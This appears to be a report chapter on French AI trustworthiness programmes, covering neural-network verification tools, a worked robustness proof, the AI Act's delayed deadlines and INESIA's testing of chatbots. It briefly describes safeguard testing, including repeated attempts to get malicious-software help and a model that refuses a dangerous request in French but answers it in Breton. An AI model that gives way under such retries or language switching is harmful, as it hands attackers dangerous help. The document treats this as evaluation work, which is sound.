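Chihani's *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* lists the eight SAIF tasks that CEA works on and the software behind them. Three are about verification: a common framework for different verification tools, methods for newer types of network such as transformers, and properties that researchers define through a generator of examples. Two are about building models, through synthetic data and through training that makes a network easier to verify. Two are about explanations, including models that justify a decision by pointing to similar past cases. The last is about monitoring and fail-safe procedures,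 and would have fit equally well in Confiance.ai.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness: small changes to an input don't change the decision. If D(x) is the system's decision on an input x, the system is locally robust at x, for a chosen margin ε, when

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, D(x′) = D(x).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single component of the input. For an image, the condition therefore allows every pixel to change at once, each by at most ε.

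Suppose that a landing aid has to recognise runway lights. It compares the brightness of a spot, x₁, with the brightness of its surroundings, x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates the score

2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.3

and accepts the spot as a runway light if the score is positive. This is a neural network with a single neuron. For a spot with brightness 0.6 against surroundings of 0.2, the score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the system accepts it.

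If each brightness can now vary by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Their difference then lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the score between 0.1 and 0.9. The score is always positive, which proves that the decision stays the same for infinitely many inputs, without testing any of them.

With ε = 0.2, the proof fails because fog could dim the light and brighten its surroundings until both are at 0.4. The contrast would disappear, the score would fall to −0.3, and the system would reject a real runway light. The decision is stable only for ε below 0.125.

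The proof also covers only one image and small changes to it. A fainter spot, with brightness 0.5 against 0.3, passes with a score of 0.1, but changing each value by 0.1 can reverse that decision. Engineers therefore repeat the proof for each image in a test set and report the share of images for which it succeeds.

CEA's tool PyRAT does this kind of calculation on full-size networks. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) explains that finding the exact range of outputs is generally too hard, so the tool calculates a range that is certain to contain it. The simplest method treats each quantity separately, as in the example above, and can give a range that is far too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1, this method puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. PyRAT also has more precise methods that track how quantities depend on each other,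 and it can split a problem into smaller cases. If the range is still too wide, the tool reports "unknown".

In industrial work that included Confiance.ai, PyRAT proved that models were robust to small changes on more than 90% of a test set. The models were 95% accurate on images of 224 by 224 pixels and had been specially trained to be easier to verify. On a public benchmark with much smaller images and a network of 2.5 million parameters, PyRAT at its best proved 32 cases out of 100, found counterexamples in 12 and left 56 undecided. A company that wants proofs probably has to plan for them before it trains the model.

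### What the engineer adds and the certifier asks

A proof of robustness leaves open whether the decision was right in the first place. If the bright spot is a car's headlamp, the landing aid will accept it just as steadily. The engineer has to supply the rest:

- The engineer defines the operating conditions, such as runways, distances and weather, and measures how much brightness varies in them. If ordinary fog changes it by 0.2, a proof for 0.1 isn't enough.
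- The training data have to include wet runways, dawn light and broken lamps, with correct labels. Confiance.ai's DQM library, which SystemX built with Atos and CEA, measures how representative and diverse a data set is and how well it covers the operating conditions.
- Tests on recorded and simulated landings show how often the system misses a light or accepts a headlamp.
- Monitoring in service detects images unlike those in the training data, so that the system can hand control back to the pilot.
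- A written safety argument connects each hazard to the evidence against it and states the assumptions, including the size of ε and the reason for choosing it.

The proof must also apply to the software that runs on the aircraft. A camera, for example, typically records brightness from 0 to 255, and the software rescales these values before passing them to the network. A proof that leaves out this step covers a different program from the one on board. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of including the rescaling in ten properties of a collision-avoidance network. With the rescaling included, the tool PyRAT ran out of time on eight properties, up from four, and another tool reported counterexamples to three properties that had none.

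A national approval authority would certify a car, while EASA certifies aircraft. EASA would want to know whether the list of hazards is complete, what failure rate the manufacturer claims and whether the tests support that rate. It would also ask whether the version on the aircraft is the one that was tested, and what happens after retraining. Given results like those of Alberti and colleagues, it would also have good reason to ask why anyone should trust the verification tool.

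Airbus has gone part of the way along this route with PyRAT. It worked on a system that warns drones of collisions, for which a large table already gives the acceptable decisions. Engineers can therefore check the network against the table, which they could never do for pedestrians or runway lights. Airbus built a hybrid that uses the network only under conditions that PyRAT has verified. It also proposed a way to certify the hybrid under ED-324/ARP6983, the aviation standard that ANITI also works on, but Lemesle and colleagues report no certificate.

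Neither PEPR IA nor Confiance.ai issues certificates. Confiance.ai did sign an agreement in 2022 with VDE, a German technology association, to work towards a French-German label for responsible AI. According to ActuIA, Confiance.ai's successor wants to contribute to a European labelling scheme. A voluntary label could help a buyer choose between suppliers, but it wouldn't replace the certification an aircraft needs before it can fly.

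### Which way the tools moved

Confiance.ai had been running for almost three years when PEPR IA's SAIF project held its first meeting, and Confiance.ai ended ten months later. PEPR IA therefore could not have laid the academic foundations for Confiance.ai to build on.

Confiance.ai also funded academic research. Its call to laboratories, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020), opened in December 2020 with a January 2021 deadline. It set aside up to 20% of the programme's budget for academic work, which would be as much as €9 million. The research problems in the call included theoretical guarantees of robustness for neural networks, which is now SAIF's subject. By October 2021 the programme had selected 11 laboratories, among them the Toulouse mathematics institute through ANITI, and had nine doctoral theses and four postdoctoral projects.

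CEA and Inria co-founded Confiance.ai and co-lead PEPR IA with CNRS. They also helped SystemX build TADkit for Confiance.ai, a toolkit for spotting anomalies in sensor readings.

The best-documented link is a pair of CEA tools, PyRAT and CAISAR. CEA has developed PyRAT, a verification tool, since 2019. CAISAR is a platform that lets engineers state a property once and send it to several verification tools, and *CAISAR* (2022) already includes PyRAT among them. Confiance.ai used both PyRAT and CAISAR on industrial problems. SAIF later helped to fund the work that Alberti and colleagues describe, and SAIF's *Publications* (2025) lists papers on both tools. When Chihani presented the plan for a common verification framework to the SAIF teams, Chihani used a slide on CAISAR to reassure them: "don't worry, we're not starting from nothing".

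So the tools went from a CEA laboratory into the industrial programme and then into the academic one, the reverse of the expected order. Some of the people who work on them went too. Augustin Lemesle, who works on PyRAT, and Julien Girard-Satabin, who works on CAISAR, both attended the project day in SAIF's *Scientific meeting 2025*. This helps continuity, but it is mostly one laboratory carrying on its work under successive grants. So far there is no documented case of a new SAIF result entering the association's catalogue, or of a SAIF researcher moving to one of its member companies.

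Licensing may be one obstacle. CAISAR is open source, like the association's own tools, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still lists PyRAT under a closed CEA licence. CEA can make PyRAT free for teaching and research, which helps SAIF's academics more than it helps carmakers.

### What the AI Act asks, and when

Confiance.ai's backers hoped that European law would create demand for its methods. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the control of electricity supply, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

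The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users clear instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. These requirements are close to the engineer's list for the landing aid, but the Act doesn't require a mathematical proof of robustness, so a company can rely on tests.

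For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems and declare that they comply, without outside certification. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Medical devices and similar products follow their own sector's approval procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

These duties were to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to regulated products in August 2027. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Other new rules began to apply on 2 December 2026, the day the EU research project THEMIS 5.0 published *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026).

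The delay probably weakens demand for compliance help in the short term. A recruitment software company that would have needed its documentation by last August can now postpone the expense for 16 months. The timing is bad for an association that wants to recruit members across Europe, and for firms such as Airbus Protect, which sells compliance tools based on the programme's work.

Confiance.ai's founders have less reason to care about the new dates. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, though the safety rules for those products are meant to take the duties into account later. The Act also exempts purely military systems, and counting bottles and inspecting welds probably aren't high-risk uses. Whatever the dates, Renault needed to convince its own quality managers, and Airbus has to convince EASA.

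The extra time could help the people who write the technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards for the Act can presume that it meets the corresponding duties, and the association has a working group that contributes to the European standards bodies. PEPR IA's budget runs until 2029, so SAIF may also have more to offer before the duties apply. Whether companies want its proofs will depend largely on whether a proof counts for more than a good test score under the standards or with regulators such as EASA.

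## INESIA and the public evaluation of AI models

The methods of PEPR IA and Confiance.ai mostly suit an organisation that builds its own AI and can change it. A ministry or hospital that uses a chatbot has usually bought it, often from an American company, and can't retrain it or look at its training data. It has to test the model from the outside or rely on someone who has. INESIA (*Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*) is the French state's attempt to build its own ability to do this testing.

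Clara Chappaz, then the minister responsible for AI, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before Paris hosted an international AI summit. The national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE), a member of INESIA, lists INESIA's three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation (LNE, 2025).

### Four members and no legal body

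INESIA has no legal body of its own. It is an arrangement between four existing organisations, which two parts of the government steer together. One is the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat-general for defence and national security. The other is the DGE, the economy ministry's business directorate, where the national AI coordinator also works. Each of the four members brings something different:

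- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers work and how to defend computer systems. It belongs to the SGDSN.
- Inria brings researchers who can develop new tests, and its links to the rest of French AI research.
- LNE brings experience of measurement. It has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics.
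- PEReN is a team of government data scientists that helps regulators to examine online platforms and their algorithms. It is attached to the DGE.

LNE has the most substantial record, but most of those 1,500 evaluations presumably dealt with narrower systems than today's chatbots. A laboratory can compare a speech recogniser's output with a correct transcript, but it has no equivalent reference for judging whether a chatbot gave a hacker useful advice.

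In August 2026, ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products and systems that contain AI, and it issued a tender for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). This is a sensible precaution in a field with few settled methods, but it also suggests that the state's experts were still working out how to evaluate AI a year and a half after INESIA began.

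CEA and CNRS, which lead PEPR IA with Inria, are not members of INESIA. CEA's absence is more surprising, because it develops PyRAT and CAISAR, the verification tools that both Confiance.ai and SAIF used. The practical loss is probably small for now, because PyRAT already struggles with networks far smaller than a large language model. But if SAIF finds a way to prove something useful about such models, Inria will be the only one of the three leaders with a direct way to bring that method into INESIA.

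### What there is to test

An engineer can list the conditions in which a car's camera has to work, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because people may use the same model to draft letters and write software. Evaluators therefore tend to start from possible harms and ask, for example, whether the model can help someone break into a network or whether it gives false medical advice.

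The SGDSN is involved in INESIA because a model that is good at finding security holes could help attackers anywhere, including against the state, whereas a faulty braking system endangers the people near one car. INESIA's roadmap also belongs with the state's security plans. In testimony to the Assemblée nationale, an official listed it among the major strategies that the state updated in 2025, alongside those for space and cybersecurity.

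A good evaluation result for a model doesn't show that a product built on it is safe. A hospital's chatbot, for example, adds its own instructions, documents and filters to the model, and any of these can introduce errors. The Grand Défi had a separate part for evaluating applications. The EU also co-funds testing and experimentation facilities for products in manufacturing, health, farming and cities. A company can use them to try out an AI-guided robot in realistic conditions before selling it. Their work is closer to Confiance.ai's than to INESIA's.

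Evaluators also need more access than a public chatbot provides, because a serious test may require the model without its safety filters or before its release. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, not INESIA, the power to demand access to general-purpose models, so INESIA has to rely on agreements with developers or on models that anyone can download.

France tried to improve this on 9 November 2026, when President Macron gathered governments and AI companies in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The developers agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already refuses outside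 testers could sign without changing anything.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, and it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration doesn't mention INESIA, although it calls for the kind of work that INESIA exists to do.

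### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that INESIA wants to know whether a chatbot will help an attacker to write malicious software. Its testers make 300 such requests, and the chatbot refuses every one. If p is the chance that any one request succeeds, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that at most about one request in a hundred gets through.

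That sounds reassuring, but an attacker can keep asking. If the success rate really is 1%, someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The testers would need about 5,800 consecutive refusals to show with the same confidence that this attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. This figure assumes that the attacker's requests resemble the testers' and that the attempts are independent. A real attacker learns from each refusal, so the true risk is probably higher.

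The failure rate also depends on how the answers are scored. If the chatbot refuses 290 of the 300 requests and gives vague answers to the other ten, the rate is 3.3% if a vague answer counts as help and zero if it doesn't. Two laboratories testing the same model can report different results for this reason alone.

Joint tests can expose such differences. INESIA takes part in them through an international network of public institutes. The network had ten members when France joined, including the institutes of the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The SGDSN reported on this work in February 2026. If several institutes test one model with the same requests and still disagree, the disagreement must come from how they ran the test, how they scored the answers, or chance, and they can investigate each. Small institutes can also use the network to share the cost of writing and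 translating tests.

INESIA released its first publications on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The institute had been inaugurated 22 months earlier. The article presents the publications as part of France's effort to gain influence over AI safety, though the country is far behind the United States and China at building models. This ambition is reasonable because testing a model costs far less than training one.

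How useful INESIA's work is to others will depend partly on how much of it becomes public. The signatories of the Paris declaration agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository. But the findings that matter most for national security, such as how far a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, are the most likely to stay secret. INESIA may well lean towards secrecy because the SGDSN is one of its overseers. If it does, a hospital that wants to compare two chatbots would get little help from the tests that take up most of the state experts' effort.

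### Money without an operator

The state reportedly planned to spend €36 million on INESIA, about half as much as PEPR IA's budget. By 30 June 2025 it had committed none of this money and had not named an operator, the body that receives the money and signs the contracts. By the same date, 35% of the funds for the strategy's second phase had been used, which the Cour des comptes considered low.

INESIA was only five months old, so having no money yet was not a serious failing. But its form may have made the delay worse, because INESIA is not a legal entity and can't receive a grant, sign a lease or hire anyone. For PEPR IA, the state could give the money to ANR, which already paid research grants. For INESIA, it had to choose among members that do different work, or find an outside body to pay all of them. Until then, the members presumably had to use their own staff and budgets.

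In September 2026, Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a CNRS information service, describes the programme as part of France 2030 and of Inria's role as "programme agency" for digital technology. In that role, Inria plans and steers national research for the state, beyond its own laboratories. Inria (2025) lists eight such programmes in support of France 2030, including ones on AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing.

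The new programme is separate from PEPR IA, which Inria can't direct alone because it leads it jointly with CEA and CNRS. The programme is worth nearly as much as three of PEPR IA's nine original projects.

The subjects overlap, though. When PEPR IA began, CEA promised evaluation methods from the programme's trust theme, and FOUNDRY studies how models withstand attacks, which evaluators also have to test. The difference is mainly timing. PEPR IA's organisers chose their topics before chatbots became common, and by 2026 it was probably easier to start a new programme than to redirect nine running projects to a new subject.

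The programme's link to INESIA is less clear. The announcement calls the programme a scientific roadmap for AI evaluation and security, which is almost INESIA's name, and Inria belongs to the institute. The obvious arrangement would be for the programme to develop tests that INESIA then uses. The €13.5 million may come out of the €36 million, which would leave €22.5 million for everything else, including the staff and computing power needed to run the tests. If it is extra money, the state has funded research on evaluation but may not yet have funded the evaluations themselves.

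### An institute or an authority

A year before INESIA was created, the French think tank Institut Montaigne proposed a more ambitious body in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). The paper pointed out that Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced safety institutes in late 2023 and that France was behind. It argued that a state needs evaluation whether or not it regulates AI, because evaluation provides a minimum safety net in the absence of strict rules, letting the government step in when a risk looks unacceptable, and helps the government update any rules it does have as the technology changes.

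Institut Montaigne proposed that France first bring existing bodies together in an evaluation centre in 2024, then create an AI authority by law, which would also help companies comply with the AI Act. INESIA is close to the first step, though about a year late, so the government and the think tank disagree less than the proposal's title suggests. Whether France should create the authority remains in dispute.

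The arguments for making INESIA a federation rather than a new authority are mostly practical. The government could set it up without waiting for parliament, and it could use LNE's laboratories and ANSSI's security experts from the start. A new authority would have had to recruit people with the same rare skills, probably from those two bodies. It would also have had fewer decisions to make than the word "authority" implies, because the EU holds the most important powers over general-purpose models.

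A federation also has weaknesses, because each member has its own director and priorities. ANSSI, for example, can hardly delay its response to a serious cyberattack to finish a model evaluation. Only INESIA's two overseers can settle such a conflict, and they may disagree. A law could give the institute its own budget and staff and protect its right to publish. Most of this would not require regulatory powers, and a small public body that only evaluates models would address the strongest objections at a lower cost than a regulatory authority.

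In April 2026 the prime minister announced a national authority for digital technology and AI. It is meant to impose security rules on the government's own ministries, a different purpose from that of the authority Institut Montaigne proposed. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, a questioner asked whether the reorganisation would affect ANSSI. If it does, it could change one of INESIA's four members without changing INESIA itself.

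CIANum, the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, would rather expand the federation. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a European network of public and private evaluators around INESIA and Europe's leading AI laboratories. The laboratories have the expertise and computing power that INESIA needs. They also sell models that INESIA may have to test, so the network would need a rule that bars companies from taking part in evaluations of their own and their competitors' products.

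### Inria on every side

Inria is the only organisation involved in Confiance.ai, PEPR IA, the AI clusters and INESIA, and it now runs the programme on evaluation research. According to Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025), the agency has its own team, with a separate person responsible for AI, and its governance includes the state and other research players.

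Having Inria as a shared member can save a lot of time. If INESIA's testers find, for example, that a model refuses a dangerous request in French but answers it in Breton, Inria can pass the problem to researchers in PEPR IA or a cluster. If nobody is working on it, Inria can include the question in a call for projects. Without a shared member, the question might have to pass between ministries first.

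The drawback is that Inria may fund a new test, employ some of the people who develop it and then help INESIA choose between that test and one from CEA or a foreign laboratory. Even acting in good faith, Inria's staff could favour the test they know, because people generally find familiar methods more convincing. CEA and CNRS could object within PEPR IA, but they have no seat at INESIA.

The DGE's position is arguably more awkward. It exists to help French business, and the national coordinator, who works there, steers a strategy that also funds the development of generative models. If INESIA found a serious flaw in a French model shortly before a large public contract, the DGE, as one of its two overseers, would have a reason to prefer a quiet correction to a published result. Inria's conflict mainly concerns methods and grants, while the DGE's could affect what the public learns about a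 product.

An outside check would help with both problems. If INESIA publishes its prompts, scoring rules and results, another institute can repeat the test, preferably a foreign one with no stake in French grants or companies. INESIA can't publish this material for tests that involve malicious software or biological weapons, since the prompts could be useful to an attacker. A partner in the international network could still repeat those tests in confidence, and INESIA could publish whether the two results agreed.
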